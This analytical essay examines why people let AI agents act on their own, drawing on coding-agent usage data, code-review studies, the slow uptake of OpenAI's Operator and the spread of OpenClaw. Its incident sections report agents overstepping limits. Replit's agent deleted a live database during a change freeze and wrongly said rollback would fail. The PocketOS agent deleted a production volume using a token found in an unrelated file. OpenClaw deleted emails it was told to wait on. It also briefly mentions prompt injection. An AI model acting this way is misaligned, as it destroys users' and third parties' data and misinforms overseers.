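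Later testimony from one buyer also supports capability as the explanation. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, called Claude Fable 5 the first model he would trust to leave running overnight. This is marketing material, but Alberti had tested nearly every Claude model in the same product. Tests and version control were available with all of them, so they were not enough to earn his trust until the model was capable enough.

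Verifiability and reversibility don't easily explain the rise either, because code was about as easy to test and restore in October as in January. They may instead explain why programmers could gain experience with longer tasks at little risk, since a task that fails on a branch does little harm.

The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons. The number of Claude Code users doubled by mid-February, which may have changed the mix of users, and people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If the second explanation is right, stakes affect how much autonomy people allow even within coding, where both kinds of project have the same tests and version control.

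Use has kept growing. A later report from Anthropic, based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, put average use at 20 hours a week. On GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, the proportion of projects with coding agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. These figures don't measure how closely people supervise the agents.

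### What tests miss

Tests can show that a fix stops a discount code from working twice. They are less useful for deciding whether the fix is clear, fits the rest of the project and will be easy to change later. Cognition asked more than twenty open-source maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to build tasks from their own projects for its benchmark FrontierCode. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task and defined what would make a change worth merging.

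The grading combines tests with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, failing any criterion that a maintainer would treat as a blocker makes the score zero in version 1.1. A run flagged for consulting sources that contain the solution also scores zero. When Cognition introduced the benchmark, it found that even the most capable models of the time struggled. The tasks are deliberately hard, so this doesn't show how agents do on everyday changes. But those models evidently fell short of what maintainers want, probably in part on qualities that tests don't measure.

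Code is therefore harder to verify than people often assume. Tests check part of the work in seconds, but a skilled reviewer still has to read the rest, as with a contract. If buyers granted autonomy only to the extent that they could verify the work, they would keep those reviewers as agents wrote more of the code.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same months gave a smaller estimate of AI's effect, about 1.5 times as many pull requests.

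Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, and still approved about half without comment. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically.

Even so, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier work declined slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that is becoming harder to maintain.

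Reversals are also a flawed measure of quality because a team reverses a change only if somebody notices that it is wrong. The number of reversals therefore rises with the error rate times the share of errors that people catch, or *p* times *d* in the earlier notation. If the agents made more mistakes but the thinner review caught fewer of them, the share of changes reversed could stay flat while more errors remained in the product, so the figures are consistent with either good agents or inattentive reviewers.

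Human review became thinner for everyone because reviewers couldn't keep up, which is the pressure Branwen predicted. The company didn't necessarily reduce review because it judged AI-written code easy to check. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. AI-authored changes were about as likely to receive human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. Easy reversal may have made the company comfortable with less review, but the study doesn't test that.

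The decline is less even in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined GitHub projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. By the end of the period, at least 17% of pull requests contained AI-written code, since many uses leave no trace. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI-written code, a rate that had hardly changed since early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs.

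That gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a few very active people probably account for it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. But their rate was only about 50% before agents were in use, so they already worked with less review than others.

Another study of open-source work, *On Autopilot?* (2026), found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. A reviewer worried about unverified work would presumably look hardest at changes from the people who know the project least.

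### More code, few more releases

Demirer and colleagues studied data on more than 100,000 developers. Tools that complete code as a person types raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the cumulative increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%.

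The effect is largest for commits, which are easy to reverse, and smallest for releases, which reach customers. This pattern fits the claim, but the study measures output, and a developer may publish few releases for reasons unrelated to caution about agents. Someone still has to decide what to build, polish it and find users. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps but no increase in total use during the first three months after launch.

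Their own explanation is that human work at each later stage limits the gain. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, a measure of how well extra output from an earlier stage can make up for a shortage of human effort at the next. A standard formula with that elasticity gives a stage's output as

*Y* = 1 / ∛(*a*/*X*³ + (1 − *a*)/*H*³)

where *X* is what arrives from the stage before, *H* is human effort and *a* is the weight on *X*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the two have equal weight and both start at 1. Raising *X* to 2.8, which matches the 180% increase in commits, raises *Y* by about 24%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

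By those numbers, and by Branwen's argument from Amdahl's law, companies stand to gain a lot from removing human reviewers. They therefore have a reason to give agents more autonomy over merging and releasing code, whether or not they have better ways to check it.

### Deleted databases

Git protects code, but a shop's orders and accounts are in a database that Git doesn't track. Recovering deleted records depends on backups, and in several accidents people were wrong about what they could recover.

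In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, whose service lets people build apps by describing them, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. He had ordered a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. According to The Stack, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company had backups and could restore a whole project in one click.

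Replit responded by separating the development database from the live one. It also improved its rollback system and developed a planning-only mode that lets people work with the agent without risking live code. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database. However, when a user publishes an app, changes to the development database's structure, including deleted tables, carry over to the live one. A user who publishes without checking those changes could presumably still lose data.

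The opposite mistake happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the accident to 24 April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, described how an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent met a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

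The volume held the live database. Deleting it took nine seconds and also removed the backups that Crane could see. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Its rules forbade destructive commands that the user had not requested, but they were text for the model to read, and nothing in Railway's system enforced them.

Crane restored a copy that was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, rental businesses had customers at the counter but no record of their bookings. Railway, the provider, later recovered the full database, according to its own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The recovery couldn't undo Saturday's disruption for the rental businesses, which had never decided to use the agent.

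Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours so that customers could restore them, but deletions through its API, which programs and agents use, took effect immediately. Railway extended the delay to the API, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) gives the PocketOS deletion as the reason. The company also delayed the deletion of backups. Crane wrote that customers couldn't limit what an access token allowed, while Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed but that Railway's setup process made the broadest one the easiest to create.

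Alexey Grigorev, who runs online data courses and writes as alexeyondata, gives the clearest account of such changes from a user's side in his post *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. In February 2026 he let Claude Code run Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud servers according to a stored description. Claude had earlier advised him to keep a new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

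Grigorev had moved to a new computer without the stored description, so Terraform began to create duplicates of everything. He stopped it and asked the agent to remove the duplicates. He then supplied the old description for comparison, but the agent replaced the new description with it and ran a command that deleted everything the old one listed. Two and a half years of students' work disappeared, along with the automatic backups. Amazon found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it after 24 hours.

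Afterward he let agents keep preparing Terraform plans but stopped them from carrying the plans out. He now reviews each plan and runs the commands himself. He also keeps separate backups, has turned on deletion protection, and restores a copy of the database every night to check that it works. This closely matches the claim, since he still accepts the agent's help with plans, which he can read and discard, but has taken back actions he may not be able to undo.

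Before the accidents, though, Grigorev and Crane had both left an agent able to delete data that they couldn't restore themselves. That fits the claim only if reversibility means what buyers believe they can undo, not what they actually can. Grigorev assumed that his backups would survive, and Crane didn't know that his token could delete anything. Agents have also been wrong about what can be undone. Replit's told its user that deleted data couldn't be recovered when it could, and the one at PocketOS treated a dangerous deletion as harmless. This is a reason for caution about Anthropic's 0.8%, which rests on a model's judgement of what people can undo.

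Accidents like these attract attention because they are dramatic, so we can't infer from them how often agents delete live data. The data was recovered in all three, which makes recovery look more dependable than it is. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that, in a July 2026 case, Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one, and the backups restored only part of the data.

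## The slow uptake of OpenAI Operator and ChatGPT agent

While programmers were learning to let coding agents work unsupervised for longer, OpenAI offered its customers an agent that could run errands on the web, such as ordering groceries, filling in forms and booking restaurants. It asked the user before doing anything hard to undo. Few people kept using it. This roughly fits the idea that buyers grant autonomy only where they can check and undo an agent's work, but other explanations fit at least as well.

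### From Operator to ChatGPT Work

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 to American subscribers of ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month (Willison, *Introducing Operator*, 2025). Operator was a computer-use agent with its own browser, which ran on OpenAI's servers. Its model took in a screenshot of the page, chose the next step, and clicked, scrolled or typed, repeating this until the task was complete or it needed the user. Because it worked through the screen, it could use websites that had no API. In the launch demonstration, a user uploaded a photo of a handwritten grocery list and asked Operator to buy everything on it through Instacart, a delivery service (Axios, *OpenAI's new Operator will do web tasks for you*, 2025).

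OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) sets out what the agent would not do alone:

- It handed the browser back to the user for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors.
- It asked for approval before significant actions, such as submitting an order or sending an email.
- On sensitive sites, such as email and financial services, it required the user to watch.
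- It declined some tasks altogether, including bank transactions and decisions about job applications.

The approvals let users check irreversible actions before the agent took them. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) explained that users could double-check the work "before it becomes permanent".

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent, which was also available on cheaper plans. It combined Operator's browser with deep research, a tool that reads many web pages and writes a report. It could also run code and make spreadsheets. Most subscribers could send it 40 requests a month, and Pro subscribers could send 400. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), it still asked permission before a purchase, required supervision when sending emails and refused bank transfers. In October 2025 OpenAI added Atlas, a browser with an optional agent mode that *Building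 Browser Agents* (2025) describes as able to plan trips or shop.

None of these products lasted. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026 with the announcement *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). The agent can operate desktop programs through the screen, and it turns material from a person's apps and files into documents, slides and spreadsheets, sometimes over several hours. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working a month later, and its help page *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to Work. Some subscribers missed the old agent. In the OpenAI forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, one wrote that Work could open LinkedIn but could not continue once it had to log in.

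### How many people used them

Around its launch, four million paying subscribers used ChatGPT agent each week, about 11% of the 35 million people who then paid for ChatGPT. A few months later, the number had fallen below one million, which would be under 3% if the number of subscribers hadn't changed. The Information, a technology news site, first reported both user counts, citing one person with knowledge of the product. OpenAI halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

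OpenAI's internal goal was for 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent. If that meant all 680 million, most of whom paid nothing and had no access to the agent, only 0.6% used it even at launch. If it meant subscribers, the agent met the goal at launch and then lost most of its users. Either way, millions of people tried the agent and stopped using it, which is more informative than low usage alone.

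By 21 July 2026, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ChatGPT Work together had more than ten million weekly users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). This company estimate doesn't count paying customers, company licences or completed tasks, and both products are available in OpenAI's desktop app on every plan, including the free one, so we can't compare it directly with four million subscribers. Codex alone had about eight million weekly users by the middle of July, so Work, which was less than two weeks old, probably added far fewer. We also can't tell much from Work's early numbers about whether people will keep using it, since use of ChatGPT agent peaked around its launch.

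Codex makes a better comparison. It came out in April 2025 and grew from five million weekly users at the end of May 2026 to eight million in mid-July. Its success fits the claim, since *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of Codex use, describes software as a field where AI's outputs are comparatively easy to verify. But more than a million people now use Codex for work outside software development, so the ease of checking code can't be its only attraction.

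### Why people stopped

According to The Information's source, people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*, which drew on the same reporting, also attributed the slow uptake to low awareness and concerns about speed, reliability and cybersecurity. Neither account gave irreversibility as a reason.

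That omission is only weak evidence against irreversibility as a cause of the slow uptake, because the reasons came from someone close to the company rather than from a survey of people who stopped using the agent. A subscriber who wouldn't trust the agent to buy a plane ticket, and had few other uses for it, might well say the problem was not knowing what it was for.

Low awareness may have limited the peak number of weekly users, but it can't explain the fall, since everyone who stopped using the agent already knew about it. The monthly limits don't directly explain the fall either, because a person needed to make only one request a week to be counted.

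Unclear purpose is a more convincing explanation for the slow uptake. OpenAI found that many Operator requests were better suited to deep research. Those users wanted information, so an agent that could make purchases offered them little extra. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was turning to specialised agents such as Shopping Research, which recommends products. Users understand what such a tool is for, and its mistakes are easier to tolerate because the shopper still decides whether to buy.

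*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) studied 31 people who were new to such agents as they used Operator and Manus, a similar agent from another company. Each participant attempted two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development. The researchers had chosen simple tasks, and most participants managed them reasonably well. Many were impressed. But 14 of the 31 met at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a bot. Operator often froze without an error message, and some people didn't notice that it had failed. Participants also found it far slower at searching than they were.

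Each task produced a plan or document that the user could read and discard, so these problems arose even where little was irreversible, and better ways of undoing actions would not have fixed them. The study can't show why subscribers left, but its participants ran into several of the reported problems within an hour.

Cybersecurity is harder to separate from irreversibility. OpenAI warned that a web page could contain hidden instructions that trick the agent into sharing private data or acting on a site where the user is logged in, an attack known as prompt injection. The user can't undo a leak once an attacker has read the data, so someone who avoided the agent for fear of such attacks would have been worried partly about irreversible harm, even if they called it a security problem.

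### How capable the agents were

At launch, Operator's model completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, which include editing files and using several programs together. People completed 72.4%. The model did better on websites. It completed 58.1% of the tasks in WebArena, which uses imitation shops and forums, compared with 78.2% for people, and 87% of those in WebVoyager, which are mostly simple tasks on real sites.

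In OpenAI's own trials, Operator entered a shopping list into a to-do app in all ten attempts, but found a house in Seattle that met a buyer's requirements in only three of ten. It found a suitable concert hall in London eight times out of ten when the request included detailed hints about using the site, and three times out of ten without them. People who didn't know how to phrase a request would often have seen it fail, so unclear purpose and poor reliability probably made each other worse.

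Agents have since become much better. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang et al., 2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 representative OSWorld tasks and measured an average score of 90.8%, at about 90 seconds per task. The comparison with Operator is rough because this test used a selection of tasks and gave partial credit, but those differences are far too small to explain the improvement.

OSWorld 2.0 is a harder test with 108 tasks, and *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that a person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task. Aggarwal and colleagues measured a score of 75.0% for Astra on a selection of these tasks, at about 15 minutes each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task with a different set-up. The agent is now faster than a person on long tasks, but Aggarwal and colleagues still consider speed and cost a major barrier. The 15-minute runs cost an average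 of $7.39 each.

Partial completion is worth less for errands than for office work. A spreadsheet that is three-quarters finished saves its owner some time, but a flight booking that is three-quarters finished is worth very little. On the *OSWorld 2* leaderboard kept by the company Steel, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with partial credit but fully completed only 41.7% of the tasks, in a run that Anthropic graded under modified rules. *CAP* (2026) tested commercial browser agents on complicated tasks that spanned several websites. Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity, had the highest partial completion score, 48.0%, but fully completed only 6.0% of tasks.

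Weak capability therefore explains much of Operator's trouble and probably some of ChatGPT agent's. If it were the whole explanation, use of agents for web errands should have recovered as the scores rose. We can't tell whether it has, because OpenAI now offers screen control as one feature of ChatGPT Work, and the published total doesn't show how many people use that feature.

### The cost of supervision

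Approval prompts may also have removed the benefit of using an agent. Suppose ordering groceries takes ten minutes by hand and fifteen with the agent. If the user spends one minute each on writing the request, logging in and approving the basket, the agent still saves seven minutes of attention. If the user has to watch the whole session, using the agent takes at least five more minutes of attention than ordering by hand.

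OpenAI required supervision for sending email, so the agent could hardly save time on a short message. For groceries it normally required only logins, payment details and an approval. Those interruptions could still be annoying. When Operator asked a participant in Shome and colleagues' study to take over and sign in to Google Slides, the participant thought they had to make the slides themselves and complained that Operator was "throwing the job back at me". The handover kept the password private, but it took the user's time without checking the agent's work for errors.

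Approval is also less informative for web errands than it seems. A traveller can check the date and price on a ticket in seconds, but the confirmation page doesn't show any better flights the agent passed over. Many of Shome and colleagues' participants wanted to pick flights themselves because their preferences about stops, times and frequent-flyer miles depended on one another and were hard to put into words. Checking an agent's choice properly would have meant repeating much of the search.

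### What people delegated to Comet

Perplexity's Comet offers a rough test of whether approvals were the main obstacle. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Comet, once started, ran on its own without ChatGPT agent's approval gates for sensitive operations. If approvals had been holding people back, Comet's users should have delegated many purchases and bookings to it.

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Harvard and Perplexity, classified all the agent requests that 100,000 randomly chosen users made between July and October 2025. It counted only requests in which the agent controlled the browser or acted in a connected app. The table gives the share of requests in each category that included a particular task. One request could include several tasks.

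| Category | Searching or preparing | Committing |
|---|---|---|
| Flights and transport | Search: 93.4% | Book: 9.5% |
| Lodging | Search: 92.9% | Book: 5.5% |
| Restaurants | Search: 73.8% | Book: 25.0% |
| Goods | Add to basket: 19.8% | Buy: 5% or less |
| Email | Write or edit: 32.8% | Send: 9.6% |
| Job applications | Search: 57.1% | Complete an application: 65.7% |
| Professional networking | Search profiles: 53.8% | Send a request or message: 31.4% |

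People search for flights many times for each one they book, with or without an agent. Yang and colleagues have no figures for what the same users did by hand, so the gap in the first five rows, which looks like caution about irreversible actions, may only reflect how people shop.

Differences among the bookings are more useful, though they give mixed evidence on reversibility. Diners can usually cancel a table for free, which could explain why users delegated restaurant bookings more often than flights. Many hotels also allow free cancellation, yet lodging had the lowest share of bookings. The size of the commitment may explain the pattern better, since diners usually pay nothing when they reserve a table.

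The last two rows are hard to reconcile with the claim. An applicant can't take back a careless application once an employer has read it, and a message to a professional contact is as irreversible as an email. Yet users asked Comet for help with both. Applications are tedious and repetitive, and someone sending fifty of them may accept a few mistakes. In the earlier formula, the benefit *B* is large and the loss from any one error is small.

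Even these figures don't show that people let Comet act alone. Yang and colleagues warn that users may delegate only parts of a task, so an applicant might let the agent fill in a form but submit it themselves. They suggest that irreversible tasks may require more reliable agents, more trust and closer supervision, but leave this question to later research. Their users were also early adopters, who were probably more willing than most people to experiment.

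### Autonomy that users were not offered

Programmers could turn off Claude Code's approval prompts, and many did, so their behaviour shows how much autonomy they wanted to grant. OpenAI made Operator and ChatGPT agent ask before a purchase. Subscribers couldn't turn this off, so they could only accept it or stop using the product. The fall from four million users to under one million therefore measures interest in a supervised agent, and doesn't show which actions people would have let it take alone.

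OpenAI's design shows that it expected irreversible actions to need more control. It focused approvals, mandatory user supervision and refusals on sending messages, making purchases and transferring money, and left searching largely unrestricted. ChatGPT Work still requires approval for important actions, but OpenAI's models now also automatically review what the agent does through connected tools. If that review is reliable, it could preserve some of the protection while taking less of the user's time.

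To isolate the effect of reversibility, a company would have to offer the same agent for refundable and non-refundable purchases, let users turn off approval for each type, and compare how often they did. Operator's history includes nothing close to this test, but it does show that letting users check actions in advance isn't enough to make an agent popular when the agent is slow or unreliable, or when the task is easier to do by hand.

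## OpenClaw, a personal agent given wide powers

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that has been available since late 2025. Anyone may read, change and run its code, and it works on the user's own computer or a rented server. It connects a language model such as Claude or GPT to the user's files, accounts and messaging apps. The user writes to it on WhatsApp or Telegram, and it can run commands, edit files, browse the web and send messages on the user's behalf. The user largely decides what it can reach and when it has to ask for approval, whereas subscribers to OpenAI's Operator couldn't switch off its requests for approval.

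OpenClaw is hard to reconcile with the claim that buyers grant autonomy where they can check and undo an agent's work. Many people gave it broad access and checked little of what it did, and it has no general undo. Git can restore a project folder, but an agent that works across email, calendars and bank accounts makes changes in many places, some of which have no way to reverse a mistake.

### How it spread

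The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger began OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. Most accounts measure its growth in GitHub stars, which users give a project to bookmark it or show approval. *The lobster sheds its shell for the third time* (Padmanabhan, 2026) reported more than 100,000 stars by 30 January and about two million visitors in one week. The count was 196,000 by 15 February (Willison, 2026) and passed 370,000 in the summer. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* put it at about 388,000 on 26 August.

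People can star a project on GitHub without installing it. *OpenClaw dépasse React sur GitHub avec 250 000 étoiles en 4 mois* reports suspicions among developers that some of the stars were bought or came from automated agents, and a disputed claim that OpenClaw starred its own project during installation. *After the Party* (2026), a study of add-on skills shared for OpenClaw, treats download counts, too, as a sign of attention rather than active use.

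China provides better evidence of use. By early March 2026, 100,000 people were using OpenClaw on one of Tencent Cloud's server products, according to China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw’s China frenzy* (2026). Nearly 1,000 people came to an event in Shenzhen where Tencent engineers installed it for them, and the queue included a retired aviation engineer and a nine-year-old. Other people paid 100 to 500 yuan for remote installation. Linux Journal's *OpenClaw in 2026* still describes it as better suited to businesses and technical users, with consumer use secondary. None of these figures shows how many people kept using it, which matters given what happened with ChatGPT agent.

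### The deleted emails

In February 2026 OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. According to TechBriefly (2026), it had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. Yue then connected it to her larger, real inbox, asked what it would archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It deleted more than 200 emails anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini hosting it. Fortune (2026) wrote that her post about this made her the most talked-about person at Meta for a day.

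LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure happened during compaction, in which an agent shortens a long conversation history to fit the model's limits. The shortened version probably left out the instruction to wait.

Yue had taken two sensible precautions. She had built up a track record with the agent, but on a small inbox that presumably never forced it to compact its history, so the good results were weak evidence of how it would handle the large one. She had also required the agent to check with her before acting, but that requirement was only text for the model to read, like the rules at PocketOS, the car rental software company whose agent deleted its live database. An agent with permission to read email but not delete it couldn't have deleted her messages, whatever it forgot.

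Yue gave the agent the power to delete but forbade it to do so on its own, so the case doesn't show that she accepted autonomous deletion. Measuring acceptance by what OpenClaw can reach on people's computers will therefore overstate what its users meant it to do alone.

The incident may also have been more reversible than it sounds. LatestLY describes the emails as deleted and archived. Archived messages stay in the account, and many email services keep deleted ones for some weeks. If the agent had instead sent 200 careless replies, Yue would have had no similar way to undo them.

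### Risk-takers, spare machines and limits set in advance

Many of OpenClaw's early users were probably enthusiasts who tolerate risk, as defenders of the claim could point out. Someone who enjoys experimenting gets a large benefit *B* from the agent, and someone with little of value on the computer risks only a small loss *L*. This explanation fits the Shenzhen queue less well, since a retiree or a child may not have known what they were risking. China Innovation Watch reports that China's industry ministry issued a security advisory after more than 40,000 OpenClaw installations were found exposed to the internet. A user who leaves an agent open to strangers by accident hasn't judged the risk acceptable. Chinese authorities were more cautious on behalf of institutions, and in March they restricted OpenClaw's use at government agencies, state-owned companies and banks.

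The enthusiasts' taste for risk could explain away almost any counterexample, so it is a weak defence of the hypothesis by itself. A fairer test is whether they were more careful with actions they couldn't undo.

The largest collection of evidence comes from *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, for which Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) gathered 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments about OpenClaw from late January to late April. They used a language model to pick out and label first-hand accounts, and analysed 73,093 of them. They didn't sort the agents' actions by reversibility, but some of the posts bear on it. One user was arranging a phone number and a debit card for the agent. Another let the agent handle outgoing messages under a single rule, "nothing sends without a human". That rule is almost exactly what the claim predicts. It cuts the number of approvals, *n* in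 the earlier formula, to one, and puts it at the step nobody can take back.

These are single posts, and the overall counts suggest that most users did not write about irreversible harm. Of the 44,767 posts that described a consequence of using OpenClaw, 15.5% were mainly about money or other metered resources and 2.3% about harm to data, systems or legal compliance. Fewer than 3% of all the posts analysed were mainly about approval or other points of human intervention. But each post received only one subject label, people who take precautions may not write about them, and one person may have written many posts.

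GitHub reports that users complained when OpenClaw's developers tightened the restrictions on where the agent could work. Steinberger said it was hard to find a balance between convenience and safe default settings.

Another defence is that people ran OpenClaw on separate machines. One user in Ma and colleagues' study put it on a server rented from Amazon to keep it away from personal files. ACCESS Newswire's *OpenClaw* (2026), a press release for a company that sells hosting, states that most users run it on a dedicated device such as an old laptop or a Mac mini. Even if that is true, it isn't necessarily a sign of caution, since the stated reason is to keep the agent online around the clock.

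Running the agent on a separate machine limits only part of the possible loss. If the agent wrecks an old laptop, the owner can wipe it and start again. But an agent with the passwords to email and bank accounts can reach them from any computer. Yue's agent ran on a Mac mini, which did not protect her inbox.

Ma and colleagues found that users tended to set limits before the agent started, by choosing which files, credentials and networks it could reach. They were less receptive to checks that interrupted the work. One user asked how to stop a Mac mini from requesting permission for things the user had already asked for. Another had to keep a browser window open and authorise each step by hand because the approval dialogs never appeared. This preference fits the formula, because a limit takes effort once and lowers *L* for every later task, while approvals take effort every time. OpenClaw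 is a counterexample to the simple claim, because its users accepted autonomy without much checking or undoing, though some of them reduced their potential losses by restricting what the agent could reach.

OpenClaw's popularity is only weak evidence that approvals held Operator back. Operator, which had to ask for approval, lost most of its users, while OpenClaw became hugely popular without having to ask. Speed doesn't explain the difference. When OpenClaw works through the screen, it takes 15 to 30 seconds per step, according to China Innovation Watch, and several minutes to log in and export a report, though slowness matters much less when nobody has to watch. But OpenClaw was also free to install, ran on newer models and worked inside chat apps that people already had open, any of which could have made it more popular.

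### The Virginia Tech experiment

Pochampally and colleagues tested how the same person treats different actions, which Reddit posts don't show. Their experiment at Virginia Tech compared sending an email with choosing a file for a graded assignment. All 20 students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw. Each session took about 45 minutes, on a computer set up with invented documents and a test email account.

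The table gives the researchers' own descriptions of the tasks and the students' average ratings, from 1 to 5.

| Task | Privacy exposure | Stakes | Label | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | Low | Low | Reversible | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | Irreversible | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
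| Compare internship offers | Low | Moderate | Reversible | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days of work | Low | Low | Reversible | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Pick the final version of an assignment | Moderate | High | Irreversible | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Participants wanted to approve the agent's work significantly more for the email than for any other task. They trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with three of the other four tasks, the exception being the two-day plan. Privacy doesn't explain the gap between the email and the assignment, because the researchers rated the two tasks as equal in privacy exposure.

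The label "irreversible" is odd for the assignment task. Handing in the wrong file may be irreversible, but the agent only picked the file and left the student to submit it. The main contrast between the tasks is therefore whether the agent takes the last step itself or leaves it to the user. This supports the part of the claim about checking in time, but it is weaker evidence about reversibility alone, since both tasks could have ended in a permanent mistake.

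The email reached another person, but it also differed from the assignment in the type of action and in its social consequences. To separate these explanations, Pochampally and colleagues call for an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility independently while keeping the stakes constant. For instance, a chat message that the sender can delete a minute later is visible to someone else but partly reversible.

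There is also reason for caution because every student did the tasks in the same order. This version of OpenClaw sent emails without showing them first, so the ratings partly reflect one product's design. The email task also received the lowest rating for success, by more than half a point. Students may have trusted the agent less with email partly because it did that task worse, but they may equally have rated its success lower because it sent the email without showing them.

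### Delegation regret

Many of the students described what Pochampally and colleagues call *delegation regret*, which a user feels when an agent does something competently but the user wishes it had asked first. This differs from disappointment at a wrong result and from confusion about what an automatic system has done. All 20 students wrote that the agent had sent the email without asking, and the researchers found a wish for a preview in 18 of the responses.

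The example is slightly awkward because the task was to write an email and send it, so these students may have regretted their own instruction as much as the agent's behaviour. The student who had told the agent to send the message but still wanted to review it explained that there might have been context to add or leave out. This again shows the value of waiting. It also shows how a buyer can grant autonomy in a few words without having thought about the last step.

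The two-day plan caused milder discomfort than the email. OpenClaw saved the schedule as a file without being asked, and eight students were surprised to find it. Nobody else could see the file, and deleting it would have taken a second, so an action evidently doesn't have to be irreversible to cause this kind of discomfort. But the average wish for approval on that task was only 2.55, so the surprise didn't lead to a general demand for control the way it did with the email.

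Afterward 18 students rated OpenClaw riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but none refused to use it again. Nine would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks. Fifteen asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. But the students had used the agent for less than an hour, while the Reddit users who complained about such prompts encountered them in ongoing use. People may want approval prompts at first and stop reading them later, as the Claude Code testers did.

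### What 289 Americans said they would delegate

The survey by Wheeler and colleagues seems to conflict with the students' strong unease about one email. Respondents rated how much of a task they would want an AI to do, and the researchers scored the answers from 0 for none to 4 for all of it. Travel had the highest average at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37, while physical health averaged 1.95 and mental health 1.51. In a quarter of the communication responses, people wanted the AI to do everything.

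The tasks explain most of this. The five communication scenarios were drafting messages, translating, summarising conversations, scheduling appointments and dealing with customer service. None described an agent sending a personal email that the user had not seen. The travel scenarios included booking a trip, but also tracking lost luggage, writing a packing list, planning a commute and recommending a restaurant. Most of these tasks leave the last step to the user, as did the internship comparison that the students were happy to delegate.

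The questions also differed. Wheeler and colleagues asked how much of the work the AI should do, while Pochampally and colleagues asked whether it should check with the user before acting. A person can want an agent to do nearly all of a task and still want to see the result before it goes out. One survey respondent wanted an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but ask before confirming any.

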